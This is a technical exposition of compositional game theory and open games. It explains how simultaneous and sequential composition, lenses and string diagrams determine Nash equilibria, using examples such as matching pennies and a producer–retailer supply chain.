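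To see why, follow what happens to player i's context as the modeller adds the other players. Each use of ⊗ fills one more place of q with another player's current move and discards that player's payoff. At the end, player i faces the function

kᵢ(x) = player i's entry of q(σ₁, …, x, …, σₙ),

with x in the i-th place. The product requires σᵢ′ to lie in argmax kᵢ for all n players at once, which is the ordinary game's best-response condition.

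The argument also requires that the way components are grouped does not matter. Bolt and colleagues show that each of three games faces the same local context in (G₁ ⊗ G₂) ⊗ G₃ as in G₁ ⊗ (G₂ ⊗ G₃). Only the brackets in the strategy profiles differ, with ((σ₁, σ₂), σ₃) for the first grouping and (σ₁, (σ₂, σ₃)) for the second. So joining a two-player component to a three-player component gives the same game as joining five players one by one.

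Hedges (2017) gives another version of the theorem in *Morphisms of open games* and admits that its proof is notably "manual". According to Hedges, the abstraction is still useful because the theorem lets a modeller express Nash equilibrium inside the algebra of open games, and then join the game to others without going back to the textbook definition.

Hedges also identifies the games in which a modeller could solve each player's problem separately and combine the answers. These are the games with separable payoffs, where each player's payoff depends only on that player's own move. The altered dilemma from earlier is one of them, because D always gives a payoff of 1 and C always gives 0. Its k₁ is the same whatever the second suspect does, so the game consists of two unrelated maximisation problems. In all other games, at least one player's context changes with the others' moves.

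### Players who match and players who differ

Players in a product can follow rules other than maximising. Ghani and colleagues extend the theorem to decisions that use any selection functions, and one game can mix several rules. Hedges and colleagues, for example, change the voting contest so that the first judge wants A to win, while the other two still only want to vote for the winner. Working through the local contexts gives four equilibria: AAA, BAA, BBB and ABB. In BAA, the first judge votes against their own favourite, but the other two votes already elect A, so switching would not change the outcome. Each of the other two judges holds a deciding vote, so either choice would be a vote for the winner.

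Ghani and colleagues also build three different games from one wiring diagram by changing only the players' rules. Two players each choose A or B, and instead of a payoff, each receives the other's move. In place of a payoff table there are two crossed wires, so q(x, y) = (y, x). When the second player's move y stays fixed, the first player's context is the constant function k₁(A) = k₁(B) = y. The two rules are

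match(k) = {x : x = k(x)}

differ(k) = {x : x ≠ k(x)}.

If y = B, then match accepts only B and differ accepts only A. Testing each of the four profiles against both players' rules gives the following results.

| First player's rule | Second player's rule | Game | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | coordination | (A, A) and (B, B) |
| differ | differ | anti-coordination | (A, B) and (B, A) |
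| match | differ | matching pennies | none |

These games have the same best-response relations as the usual numerical versions, in which a player gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. The coordination game is known as Meeting in New York. In Hedges and colleagues' version, two strangers each go to either Grand Central Terminal or the Empire State Building and want only to meet. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, and the product does not select between them. Matching pennies can model a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper wants to choose the same side as the kicker and the kicker wants to choose the other side. In both games, match and differ describe what the players want without numerical payoffs.

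*The algebra of predicting agents* (2018) mainly studies players who follow match. Such a player's move is in effect a prediction of what will come back, and the move is good if the prediction comes true. Match is the fixed-point rule without its fallback, which accepts every move when there is no fixed point. Dropping the fallback makes no difference here, because a constant function always has a fixed point. It would matter in a vote decided by minority rule, where a judge with the deciding vote always elects the contestant they voted against. Under match, such a judge would accept no vote, so a profile that put a judge in this position could never be an equilibrium.

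In matching pennies, both rules always accept some move, but no pair of moves satisfies both players. The second player wants to switch at (A, A) and (B, B), and the first player wants to switch at (A, B) and (B, A). Hedges gives the same example with a single number, 1 if the coins match and 0 if not, which one player maximises and the other minimises. Argmax and argmin each return at least one move, but their product is empty. Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if players may randomise, but the definitions here allow only deterministic strategies.

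### Recording best responses or only equilibria

Atkey, Kupke and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally*, choose the simpler definition of an open game, with an equilibrium function E in place of the best-response relation B, and show how to recover the version with B. The product works in the same way for both. With the same k₁ and k₂ as before, (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium of G₁ ⊗ G₂ exactly when

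σ₁ ∈ E₁(x₁, k₁) and σ₂ ∈ E₂(x₂, k₂).

The two versions always give the same equilibria for a product, because a pair of strategies is a best response to itself exactly when each strategy meets the best-response condition of its own component.

B and E differ away from equilibrium. Suppose the two players in matching pennies swap roles, so that the first now wants to differ and the second wants to match. E is empty for both versions of the game, but B changes. The best response to (A, A) is (A, B) in the original game and (B, A) after the swap, and the cycle of best responses reverses direction.

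B also allows a mistake that cannot occur with E, which uses only one profile. The context k₁ must contain the other side's old strategy σ₂, but a modeller or programmer could easily use the new strategy σ₂′ instead, which lets the other side move during the test. Take the coordination game at (A, B), where the two strangers have missed each other. The correct best response is (B, A), since each goes to where the other was. With the mistake, the best responses are (A, A) and (B, B). The faulty relation still has the right equilibria, because σ₂ and σ₂′ are the same there, so checking the equilibria would not reveal the error.

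Atkey and colleagues show that the construction using E still works if each test returns a richer value than yes or no, provided there is a suitable way to combine the values in place of "and". Hedges's software uses this to collect more detailed diagnostics when it checks whether a profile is an equilibrium.

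## Combining components that move one after another

The Nash product suits players who cannot see each other's moves. When one component acts after another, the later one can observe what the earlier one did, and the earlier one's payoff may depend on the reply. Sequential composition, written H∘G where G moves first, connects the two in both directions. The output of G becomes the observation of H, and the coutility of H becomes the utility of G. The order of the letters follows function composition, where (g∘f)(x) means g(f(x)).

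The retailer from earlier now buys from a producer that has no costs, sets the wholesale price at 2 or 5, and wants the largest possible payment. The producer observes nothing, so it is a decision G: (1, 1) → ({2, 5}, ℝ). The retailer is a component H: ({2, 5}, ℝ) → ({0, 1, 2}, ℝ). The right end of G and the left end of H are the same pair of sets, so prices can go from G to H while payments go from H to G. The joined game has type (1, 1) → ({0, 1, 2}, ℝ), and only its connection to the consumers remains open.

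Components whose ends do not match cannot be joined. If only the order of the wires differs, Hedges and colleagues first add a component that crosses the wires.

### The four parts of H∘G

For any two open games G: (X, S) → (Y, R) and H: (Y, R) → (Z, Q), Ghani and colleagues define H∘G: (X, S) → (Z, Q) as follows.

- Strategy profiles: Σ is the set of pairs (σ, τ), with σ from G and τ from H.
- Play: P((σ, τ), x) = P_H(τ, P_G(σ, x)).
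- Coplay: C((σ, τ), x, r) = C_G(σ, x, C_H(τ, P_G(σ, x), r)).
- Best response: (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) in the context (x, k) exactly when (σ, σ′) ∈ B_G(x, k′) and (τ, τ′) ∈ B_H(P_G(σ, x), k), where k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

The play function runs G on the observation x and then runs H on the result. If the producer's strategy is to set a price of 5 and the retailer's plan is to buy one unit at that price, the joined game outputs the quantity 1.

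The coplay formula is easy to follow in an example, although Hedges calls it "hard or impossible to justify on intuitive grounds". Suppose a tax office takes half of any payment made at the price of 5 and nothing at the price of 2. This is a lens T that passes the price on unchanged and has the backward function u(2, r) = r and u(5, r) = r/2. In the composite H∘T, the retailer comes after the tax office. At price 5, with one unit bought, T passes on the price, so y = 5. The retailer's coplay function then returns a payment of 5, and T turns this into 2.5, which leaves at the left end. T uses the price to choose the tax rate, and H uses it to compute the payment, so P_G appears inside the formula.

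The best-response function gives each component its own context, as the Nash product does. G observes x, like the whole game, and k′ determines its utility. If G outputs y, H responds with the move P_H(τ, y). The outside world returns k(P_H(τ, y)), and the coplay function of H converts that value into the element of R that G receives. Since k′ does this for every y in Y, the players in G can compare their moves with the alternatives.

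H observes P_G(σ, x), the move that G makes under the current profile. H's payoff function is k itself, because H is the last component.

When a player considers a deviation, the Nash product keeps the other side's move fixed, whereas k′ fixes only the other side's strategy τ, so the resulting move can change with y. The producer therefore takes into account that the retailer may buy less at a higher price. Ghani contrasts this with the earlier way of sequencing selection functions, which takes the first game's utility function from outside, although in practice it results from what happens in the second game.

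### A chain of lenses

The same definition is shorter in terms of lenses. For fixed strategies, G is a lens G_σ and H is a lens H_τ, and the two parts of the context are lenses too. Together they form a chain:

(1, 1) → (X, S) → (Y, R) → (Z, Q) → (1, 1)

The four arrows are x, G_σ, H_τ and k. The play and coplay functions of H∘G are the two halves of the composite lens H_τ∘G_σ. To find the context of one component, a modeller takes that component out of the chain and joins up whatever remains on each side. G has x on its left and k∘H_τ on its right. H has G_σ∘x on its left and k on its right. Bolt and colleagues use this to write the best responses to (σ, τ) as a product of two sets:

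B_G(x, k∘H_τ)(σ) × B_H(G_σ∘x, k)(τ).

By the rule for composing lenses, k∘H_τ equals k′. Bolt and colleagues remark that the definition would look ad hoc without lenses.

Grouping does not matter, because in a chain of three components the middle one has everything before it on its left and everything after it on its right, whichever pair the modeller joins first. Placing the tax office between the producer and the retailer gives H∘T∘G. An economist may treat T as part of the producer's business or the retailer's, and both models have the same equilibria.

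*Open games* (Hedges, 2020) introduces lenses together with the chain rule of calculus, which has the same form as lens composition. Suppose each lens sends a number forwards through a function, f or g, and multiplies the value coming back by that function's slope. If f comes first, the combined lens multiplies by g′(f(x)) and then by f′(x), which is the chain rule for the derivative of g(f(x)). The slope of g must be taken at f(x), the output of the first step, just as the retailer's payment must be worked out at the price the producer set.

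### The producer and the retailer

The consumers are the same as before, and k gives the retailer's revenue from them. The retailer's coplay function ignores this revenue, so the producer's context simplifies to

k′(p) = p·τ(p).

A profile consists of a price σ and a plan τ, and there are 2 × 9 = 18 profiles. A profile is an equilibrium if the price σ maximises k′ and the quantity τ(σ) maximises the retailer's profit k(q) − σ·q. As calculated earlier, the retailer's profit is highest at two units if the price is 2, and at one unit if the price is 5.

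In one profile, the producer sets price 5 and the retailer plans to buy two units at price 2 and one at price 5. The producer compares k′(2) = 2·2 = 4 with k′(5) = 5·1 = 5, so 5 is the better price. At that price the retailer buys one unit, which is the best quantity, so both checks succeed.

If the retailer keeps the same plan and the producer sets a price of 2, the retailer's check still succeeds, because two units is the best quantity at that price. But the producer gets 4 and could get 5, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

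The table shows the results of both checks for all 18 profiles. Each row is one plan for the retailer, and the last two columns show the outcome for each price.

| τ(2), τ(5) | k′(2) | k′(5) | Producer sets 2 | Producer sets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | retailer fails | retailer fails |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 5 | both fail | **equilibrium** |
| 0, 2 | 0 | 10 | both fail | retailer fails |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | retailer fails | both fail |
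| 1, 1 | 2 | 5 | both fail | **equilibrium** |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 10 | both fail | retailer fails |
| 2, 0 | 4 | 0 | **equilibrium** | both fail |
| 2, 1 | 4 | 5 | producer fails | **equilibrium** |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 10 | producer fails | retailer fails |

Four profiles are equilibria. In three of them, the price is 5 and the retailer buys one unit. These three differ only in what the retailer would have done at price 2. Even if the retailer planned to buy two units at that price, the producer would earn only 4, so the producer has no reason to change the price.

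In the fourth equilibrium, the price is 2 and the retailer buys two units but plans to buy nothing at price 5. The producer earns only 4, and the retailer makes a profit of 5 instead of 1. The retailer's plan is suspect because a retailer facing a price of 5 would do better to buy one unit. Sequential composition still allows this plan because it checks H only at the price G outputs. Bolt and colleagues stress that the fixed points of such games are ordinary Nash equilibria and need not satisfy any stricter condition.

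The best-response relation also covers profiles that are not equilibria. Suppose the producer sets a price of 2, and the retailer plans to buy two units at price 2 and one at price 5. In every best response, the producer switches to 5. The retailer's new plan only has to be optimal at the old price of 2, so it can prescribe any quantity at price 5. The profile therefore has three best responses, only one of which is an equilibrium.

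Some other methods of linking games put the equilibrium value of a later game into the payoffs of an earlier one, an idea that *Game Petri Nets* (2026) builds on. In this example, that would give the producer 4 at price 2 and 5 at price 5, whatever the retailer's plan, and only the price of 5 would remain an equilibrium choice. An open game instead passes back the value that results from the plan in the profile, even if that plan is bad. A modeller therefore does not have to solve the later game first, or choose between its equilibria if it has several.

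Inserting the tax office changes k′ but leaves the producer and the retailer unchanged. The producer now keeps 2.5 per unit at price 5, so k′(5) = 2.5·τ(5). There are still four equilibria, but not the same four. If the retailer plans to buy two units at price 2 and one at price 5, the equilibrium price falls from 5 to 2, because the producer now keeps 4 in total at the low price and 2.5 at the high one.

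### Making the first move visible

The set Y, where G and H meet, does not appear in the type of H∘G. The retailer observes the producer's price but does not pass it forward, so anything attached after the retailer can depend on the quantity but not on the price. This is not a problem in the example, because the retailer uses the price to calculate the payment and returns that payment to the producer.

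Plain sequential composition does not work for the ultimatum game, which Hedges and colleagues use as their sequential example. One player proposes how to divide a pie of size N, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player accepts, each gets the proposed share, and otherwise both get nothing. The payoffs depend on both the proposal and the answer, but a plain composite would output only the answer. The two decisions also cannot be joined directly, because the first has the right end (X, ℝ) and the second has the left end (X, 1), since a decision returns nothing to earlier components.

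The remedy is a component without players that copies its input, Δ(x) = (x, x). One copy goes to the second player as an observation, and the other travels past that player to the right end. Ghani and colleagues build the copied decision from this component, a plain wire and an ordinary decision D:

D^Δ = (id ⊗ D)∘(Δ, 1): (X, 1) → (X × Y, ℝ).

Here id is the plain wire, which passes x on unchanged. The rules for ∘ and ⊗ then determine the parts of D^Δ:

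- Σ = the set of all functions from X to Y
- P(σ, x) = (x, σ(x))
- C(σ, x, r) = *
- (σ, σ′) is in B(x, k) exactly when σ′(x) maximises k(x, y) over y in Y.

The last line follows because the copying component passes x to both the wire and the decision, and the Nash product then evaluates the decision with the wire's output held at x. This turns the two-argument function k into the one-argument function k(x, −).

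Joining a first player who picks from X to a copied decision gives the general two-player sequential game. The first player's payoff returns along its own wire, which runs past the second player. A profile is a move σ₁ and a plan σ₂: X → Y. For a payoff function q, the pair (σ₁′, σ₂′) is a best response to (σ₁, σ₂) exactly when

σ₁′ maximises the first entry of q(x, σ₂(x)) over x in X, and

σ₂′(σ₁) maximises the second entry of q(σ₁, y) over y in Y.

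Adding the extra wire to matching pennies changes its equilibria, although the payoff table and the players' aims stay the same. In the simultaneous version, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the second player sees the first player's coin and wants to differ, the plan "always show the other side" wins whatever the first player does. The first player then gets 0 from either side and has no reason to switch, so there are two equilibria, one for each side the first player might show. If the second player instead plans to show B in both cases and the first player shows A, the second player still wins, but the profile is not an equilibrium because the first player could win by showing B.

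### Any number of stages

The same step can be repeated to build a game in which n different players move in turn and each sees all the earlier moves. Ghani and colleagues start with the empty game G₀: (1, 1) → (1, 1) and construct

Gᵢ: (1, 1) → (X₁ × … × Xᵢ, ℝⁱ)

one player at a time. To get from Gᵢ to Gᵢ₊₁, a modeller copies all the moves made so far, gives one copy to a new decision that picks from Xᵢ₊₁, and sends the other copy on to the right end. The payoffs of the first i players run back past the new player on wires of their own.

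Ghani and colleagues prove that the strategy profiles of Gₙ are exactly those of the classical n-player sequential game, in which player i's strategy is a function from X₁ × … × Xᵢ₋₁ to Xᵢ. They also prove that for every payoff function q, the relation B(*, q) is the classical best-response relation, so its fixed points are the pure Nash equilibria.

With three players, the contexts are as follows.

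| Player | Payoff function the player faces |
|---|---|
| 1 | x ↦ first entry of q(x, σ₂(x), σ₃(x, σ₂(x))) |
| 2 | y ↦ second entry of q(σ₁, y, σ₃(σ₁, y)) |
| 3 | z ↦ third entry of q(σ₁, σ₂(σ₁), z) |

Each use of ∘ fills the last open place of q with the next player's planned reply and drops that player's payoff. When player 2 considers another move, player 1's move stays fixed because it has already happened, while player 3's move follows from the plan σ₃. These conditions are easy to write down, but testing every profile quickly becomes impractical as players are added. If each player has two moves, three players have 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 profiles, and five players have more than two billion.

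The theorem covers games in which the stage number alone determines who moves and what moves are available, which excludes a bargaining game that ends as soon as somebody accepts an offer. Game theorists usually draw such games as trees, called extensive-form games, in which each node belongs to a player and each branch is a move. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* gave the first convincing translation of all these trees into open games. It adds an operator called external choice, which combines several games into one, and the input determines which is played. The players need a strategy for each game but receive payoffs only from the one they play. Every node of the tree then becomes a decision followed by an external choice among the games that start at its branches.

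The translation also handles players who cannot tell some nodes apart. A player must make the same move at all such nodes, so the translation lets the player choose once and copies the choice to each node. Whether or not a tree has such nodes, the translated game has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

### One price-setter and two rivals

Economic situations often combine sequential and simultaneous moves. Ghani and colleagues describe a tyre monopolist who sets a price and two rival car manufacturers who see it and then simultaneously decide how much to produce. The model is the monopolist's decision, followed by a component that copies the price, followed by the product of the manufacturers' two decisions.

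The producer and the two rival retailers from earlier fit the same pattern. Let H₁ and H₂ be the retailers, who sell to the same consumers. Between them and the producer G, the modeller places a lens M with

v(p) = (p, p) and u(p, (r₁, r₂)) = r₁ + r₂.

M gives both retailers the same price going forwards and adds up their payments going backwards, so the producer receives a single number. The game is (H₁ ⊗ H₂)∘M∘G. A profile consists of a price and a plan for each retailer, so there are 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 profiles.

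The rule for ∘ gives the producer the context k′(p) = p·(τ₁(p) + τ₂(p)) and gives the two retailers the price σ that the producer actually sets. As before, the rule for ⊗ evaluates each retailer with the other's quantity held fixed. But when the producer considers another price, both retailers' quantities can change, because both retailers see the price.

| Price | Quantities that are best replies to each other | Producer's income |
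|---|---|---|
| 2 | one unit each | 4 |
| 5 | one unit for one retailer, none for the other | 5 |

Thirteen of the 162 profiles are equilibria. In twelve of them, the price is 5 and one retailer buys a single unit. Either retailer can be the buyer, and in each case there are six pairs of plans for price 2 that total at most two units, too few for the producer to gain by lowering the price. In the other equilibrium, the price is 2, each retailer buys one unit, and both plan to buy nothing at price 5.

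In a tree, the modeller would have to put one retailer first and then add that the other does not know what the first did, although neither really moves first. Ghani and colleagues therefore consider the open game a more appropriate picture of the economic situation, with each firm as a separate component and a wire wherever one firm can observe another.

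## What an assembled game inherits from its parts

A modeller who builds a market out of a dozen components makes many choices that have nothing to do with the market, such as which two components to join first, and the equilibria should not depend on them. Three components in a row, or three side by side, already give the same game however the modeller groups them. A model that uses both arrangements needs one more law to ensure that such choices don't matter.

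### Rows first or columns first

Suppose two producers each supply one retailer, and both retailers sell to the same consumers as before. Each retailer sees only its own producer's price. To make the producers depend on the consumers too, let each producer receive a tenth of its retailer's revenue on top of the price per unit. Call the producers G₁ and G₂ and the retailers H₁ and H₂. The modeller can assemble them in two ways:

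(H₁ ⊗ H₂)∘(G₁ ⊗ G₂) or (H₁∘G₁) ⊗ (H₂∘G₂).

The first way puts the producers in one row and the retailers in another, then joins the rows. The second builds two supply chains and places them side by side. Both ways give the same game by the interchange law, which Hedges proves for all open games whose ends match.

The proof compares the contexts each component faces. In one profile, both producers charge 2, the second retailer buys one unit at price 2 and none at price 5, and the first retailer buys one unit at either price. The first producer's context should be the same in both assemblies.

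- **Rows first.** The rule for ⊗ holds the second producer's price at 2, so the second retailer sells one unit. The first retailer also sells one unit, whichever price it faces, and earns 4.5. The first producer therefore gets 2 + 0.45 = 2.45 at price 2 and 5 + 0.45 = 5.45 at price 5.
- **Columns first.** The rule for ⊗ holds the second chain's output at one unit, so the first retailer's revenues from zero, one and two units are 0, 4.5 and 6. The rule for ∘ then passes these revenues back through the first retailer's plan, which again gives 2.45 and 5.45.

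One calculation fixes a price and the other fixes a quantity, but the second retailer sees only the price of 2, so its quantity is one unit in both. For general components, both calculations give G₁ the function

y ↦ C_H₁(τ₁, y, π₀k(P_H₁(τ₁, y), z)),

where z is the second chain's output under the current profile. The other three components also face the same context in both assemblies. Only the brackets in the profile change, from ((σ₁, σ₂), (τ₁, τ₂)) to ((σ₁, τ₁), (σ₂, τ₂)), and modellers treat games that differ only in this way as equal. If the second retailer could also see the first producer's price, the two chains would not be separate components, and the modeller would have to assemble the game row by row.

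The interchange law also connects simultaneous and sequential play. Joining the plain wire id, also called an identity, to a component makes no difference. Putting identities in two of the four places gives

G₁ ⊗ G₂ = (id ⊗ G₂)∘(G₁ ⊗ id) = (G₁ ⊗ id)∘(id ⊗ G₂).

G₁ is played first in the middle expression and G₂ in the last one, but players in one game don't see the moves made in the other. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore the same game whichever suspect the police question first, as long as neither learns what the other chose. Hedges notes that "simultaneous" means only that players choose independently, regardless of timing.

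Mathematicians call a system that obeys these laws a symmetric monoidal category. In a category, components with matching ends join end to end, the order in which the joins are grouped does not matter, and every end has an identity. "Monoidal" adds a side-by-side operation that satisfies the interchange law and has a neutral element, which for open games is the identity on (1, 1). "Symmetric" means that a component can swap two neighbouring wires, and that swapping them twice restores the original order. Bolt and colleagues prove that deterministic open games have all these properties.

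Open games obey the same laws as functions and electrical circuits, so theorems that hold for every system with these laws also hold for games. A new rule for joining games can easily break these laws. In his 2016 thesis, Hedges tried to build a stricter notion of equilibrium into sequential composition (∘), and the interchange law failed.

### Drawing a game

People who work with open games usually draw them as string diagrams. Each component is a box, and time runs from left to right. Wires pointing right carry observations and moves, and wires pointing left carry payoffs. The modeller joins two components end to end by connecting their wires, or side by side by drawing one above the other.

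The diagram of the prisoner's dilemma has a box on the left for each suspect, with a wire running from each to a box for the payoff table. Two wires leave the table on the right, make a U-turn and run back to the suspects. The U-turn is the counit, which turns a calculated value into a payoff. If the second suspect can see the first one's move, the first suspect's wire splits in two. One branch goes to the second suspect and the other goes to the table, so the wires show who knows what.

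A diagram has no brackets, and it does not fix an order between boxes that no wire connects. The three expressions for G₁ ⊗ G₂ above therefore give the same diagram, up to sliding a box left or right. A diagram of a game has a definite meaning only if all the formulas it could stand for give the same game. André Joyal and Ross Street proved in 1991 that all such formulas agree for ordinary diagrams in symmetric monoidal categories, whose wires never turn back. Wires do turn back in diagrams of games, so at first people could use these diagrams only as an informal aid.

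Hedges (2017), in *Coherence for lenses and open games*, proved that once a modeller has chosen an open game for each box, every permitted drawing of boxes and wires stands for exactly one open game. Moving the boxes and wires without changing any connections does not change that game.

The theorem also allows a box to pass around a U-turn and come out mirrored, a move that ordinary diagrams lack. Suppose consumers pay in euros and the retailer counts profits in dollars. The modeller can convert the revenue before the U-turn, on its way forwards, or after it, on its way back as a payoff. The retailer receives the same number of dollars either way.

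A box can pass around a U-turn only if it consists of two separate functions, one for each direction, so that the backward function does not depend on what went forward. Currency conversion meets this condition, but the fine on a suspect who defects does not, because it depends on the suspect's move. Decisions do not meet it either.

Hedges's proof splits any rearrangement into three steps. The first and third slide boxes without mirroring them, and Joyal and Street's theorem covers both. The second moves one group of boxes around a bend together, and the U-turn rule covers it.

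Wires can turn from forwards to backwards but never the other way, so each wire turns at most once. A modeller can therefore work out any permitted drawing in two passes, first calculating all the moves from left to right and then all the payoffs from right to left. If wires could also turn from backwards to forwards, they could form a closed loop, in which a value would depend on itself. Ghani and colleagues point out that, because of this restriction, joining open games does not require an operation for feedback.

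Hedges grants that it is "reasonable" to complain that the drawings show nothing about equilibria. The coordination game and matching pennies, for example, can have the same drawing but different equilibria. To find the equilibria, a modeller still has to work out what the drawing stands for.

Some games are also equivalent even though no rearrangement turns one drawing into the other. With pure strategies, only each player's ranking of the outcomes matters. If the payoff of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma becomes 30, all the best responses stay the same, but the payoff table's box contains a different function.

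### Letting wires bend both ways

In *The game semantics of game theory*, Hedges builds a second kind of open game, the computable open game, in which wires can bend in both directions. This allows closed loops, so the theory must define how their values are computed. Every set gets an extra element ⊥, which means "no answer yet". Every value in a loop starts as ⊥, and the functions are applied repeatedly until the values stop changing. The functions must be continuous, which means roughly that adding information to a function's input never changes an answer already in its output.

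This determines the outcome of the version of matching pennies in which each player's move can depend on the other's. The first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. A strategy is a function from the other player's coin to one's own. A player who always shows A does so even when the input is ⊥. A player who copies the other's coin, or shows the opposite side, returns ⊥ until the other player has moved.

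| First player's strategy | Second player's strategy | Result | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | always B | A and B | no, the first player would switch |
| copy the other coin | always A | A and A | yes |
| always A | show the opposite side | A and B | yes |
| copy the other coin | show the opposite side | ⊥ and ⊥ | no, either player would rather move |

In the last row both players wait. Hedges assumes that any payoff is better than none, so each player would rather move and lose than wait forever. In each of the table's two equilibria, one player commits to a side and the other responds.

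In exchange for this freedom, payoffs can no longer be plain real numbers, because the theory also has to represent payoffs that are still being calculated, for instance as intervals that shrink as the calculation proceeds. Hedges leaves the choice of representation open and sees no suitable way to translate all ordinary open games into the new setting, so results about one kind of game do not automatically hold for the other.

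### How equilibria combine

The laws of composition guarantee that an assembled game is well defined. To find its equilibria, let E_G(x, k) be the set of equilibria of a component G in the context (x, k). A profile σ is in this set exactly when it is a best response to itself, meaning (σ, σ) ∈ B_G(x, k).

Now take the best-response rule for H∘G and use the same profile as both the old and the new one:

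(σ, τ) ∈ E_H∘G(x, k)

exactly when ((σ, τ), (σ, τ)) ∈ B_H∘G(x, k)

exactly when (σ, σ) ∈ B_G(x, k′) and (τ, τ) ∈ B_H(P_G(σ, x), k)

exactly when σ ∈ E_G(x, k′) and τ ∈ E_H(P_G(σ, x), k).

Here k′ is again the payoff function passed back to G through H. The same substitution gives the rule already stated for simultaneous moves, that (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium of G₁ ⊗ G₂ exactly when each σᵢ is an equilibrium of Gᵢ in a context that holds the other component's move fixed.

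If G or H is itself made of smaller components, the same two rules apply inside it, down to the basic components. So in every game built with ∘ and ⊗, **a profile is an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when each part of it is an equilibrium of its own component, in the context that the other parts create.** Components without players add no condition, so the only requirement is that, at each decision, the player's move maximises the payoff function that the player faces.

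For example, suppose both producers in the two supply chains charge 2, and both retailers plan to buy one unit at price 2 and none at price 5. There are four conditions to check, but two calculations are enough because the chains are alike.

| Component | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | 2.45 at price 2, 0 at price 5 | 2 is the better price |
| Retailer, at price 2 | profits of 0, 2.05 and 1.4 from zero, one and two units | one unit is best |

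The retailer keeps nine tenths of its revenue, so one unit brings 0.9 × 4.5 − 2 = 2.05. All four components pass, and the profile is an equilibrium.

If the first retailer instead plans to buy one unit at either price, the first producer's equilibrium condition fails, because the producer gets 2.45 but could get 5.45 by switching to the other price. The other three components' conditions still hold, because the first retailer still buys the best quantity at the price it sees and nothing has changed for the second chain. The profile is no longer an equilibrium, and the failed condition shows which player has a reason to deviate.

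Strategies σ for G and τ for H form an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when each is an equilibrium of its own part in the context that part faces. G's context depends on τ and H's context depends on σ, so in general a modeller cannot calculate one list of equilibria for G and another for H and then pair them up.

### What the whole does not inherit

As the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggested, the equilibria of closed games do not determine what happens when their players meet someone new. For example, one player choosing between L and R might always pick L, whatever the payoffs, while another picks whichever pays more. If each plays alone and receives 1 for L and 0 for R, both games have L as their only equilibrium. They even have the same best-response relation, so they are equal as closed games.

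Now suppose each of them plays a coordination game with another maximiser, in which both players get 1 if their moves match and 0 otherwise.

| First player | Equilibria with a second maximiser |
|---|---|
| always picks L | (L, L) |
| maximises | (L, L) and (R, R) |

The maximiser has a second equilibrium because R is the best move when the other player picks R, which never happened when the maximiser played alone. Any formula that used only the equilibria of the two closed games would give the same answer in both rows, so it would be wrong in at least one. The open versions of the two players differ because they have different best responses in contexts that favour R.

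A modeller can join two closed games, but nothing passes between them. Each has only one context, so the equilibria of the joined game are all the pairs with one equilibrium from each game. To let players in different components affect each other, the modeller has to join the components before closing the game.

A joined game can also lack an equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player has a best move in every context, but no pair of moves is a best response for both players.

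Conversely, a game can have an equilibrium even when one of its components has none in some contexts. Suppose a newcomer can stay out and receive 1, or enter and receive 0, and two other players play matching pennies only if the newcomer enters. If the newcomer stays out, nobody gains by deviating, so the game has an equilibrium. The other two players would have no equilibrium if the newcomer entered, but an ordinary Nash equilibrium doesn't require one in a part of the game that isn't reached.

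Efficiency is a third property that can be lost, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The original producer and retailer lose money in a similar way. In three of their four equilibria, the price is 5, the retailer sells one unit, and consumers pay 6. A single firm that owned both would sell two units and receive 9. Economists call this loss double marginalisation, because each firm adds its own margin without counting the other's lost income. The open game reproduces the loss correctly because its rules check whether each player is doing well, and no player's payoff is the total.

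Some properties carry over to the assembled game. Joining components without players gives another component without players. If each part of a profile is an equilibrium of its component in every context, the whole profile is an equilibrium of the assembled game in every context. This second property is rarely useful for real players, because when a maximiser has two or more moves, each move is suboptimal in some context.

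### Checking a profile and finding one

The rule for combining equilibria makes it easy to check whether a proposed profile is an equilibrium, but it gives no method for finding one. If ten players move at the same time and each has two possible moves, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 profiles. Checking one profile takes ten comparisons, one for each player, to see whether that player would gain by switching moves. With twenty players, there are more than a million profiles, but checking one takes only twenty comparisons.

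The difference is larger in sequential games, because a strategy is a plan for every situation. The game with five players who move in turn has more than two billion profiles, and the fifth player alone has 65,536 plans. Checking a profile still takes only five comparisons, because each player's move needs checking only in the situation that actually arises. Each comparison requires playing out the rest of the game after the changed move.

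Ghani and colleagues hoped that composition would also help with finding equilibria. They acknowledged that even approximate solutions of arbitrary games are hard to compute, but pointed out that the hardness results usually concern games written down as a single object, such as a full payoff table. A method that used information about how a game was built might do better. Economists already solve large models by combining numerical techniques such as function approximation, root finding and random sampling. Ghani and colleagues suggested choosing a technique for each component and combining the techniques in the same way as the components.

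Composition alone cannot make every game easy to solve. This follows from a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. No known method solves every case of this problem quickly.

Any such formula can be turned into an open game. Each variable has its own player, who chooses its value and always receives 0, so is satisfied with any choice. A component without players then evaluates the formula. Two more players play matching pennies, but both receive 0 if the formula is true.

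If some choice of values makes the formula true, those values form an equilibrium together with any moves by the last two players. Otherwise, the last two players are always playing matching pennies, and there is no pure equilibrium. The game is about as large as the formula, so a method that quickly found pure equilibria in every open game, or showed that there were none, would also quickly solve satisfiability.

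Games with a simpler structure can be much easier to solve. In a chain, a modeller can start at the end, using Hedges's generalisation of backward induction. If a plan for the last component is an equilibrium whatever that component observes, the modeller can fix this plan and look for an equilibrium of the earlier component against it. For the original producer and retailer, the modeller fixes the retailer's best plan and compares the producer's two prices against it. This gives an equilibrium without checking all 18 profiles. The method does not find every equilibrium, however, and when components move at the same time, there is no last component to start from.

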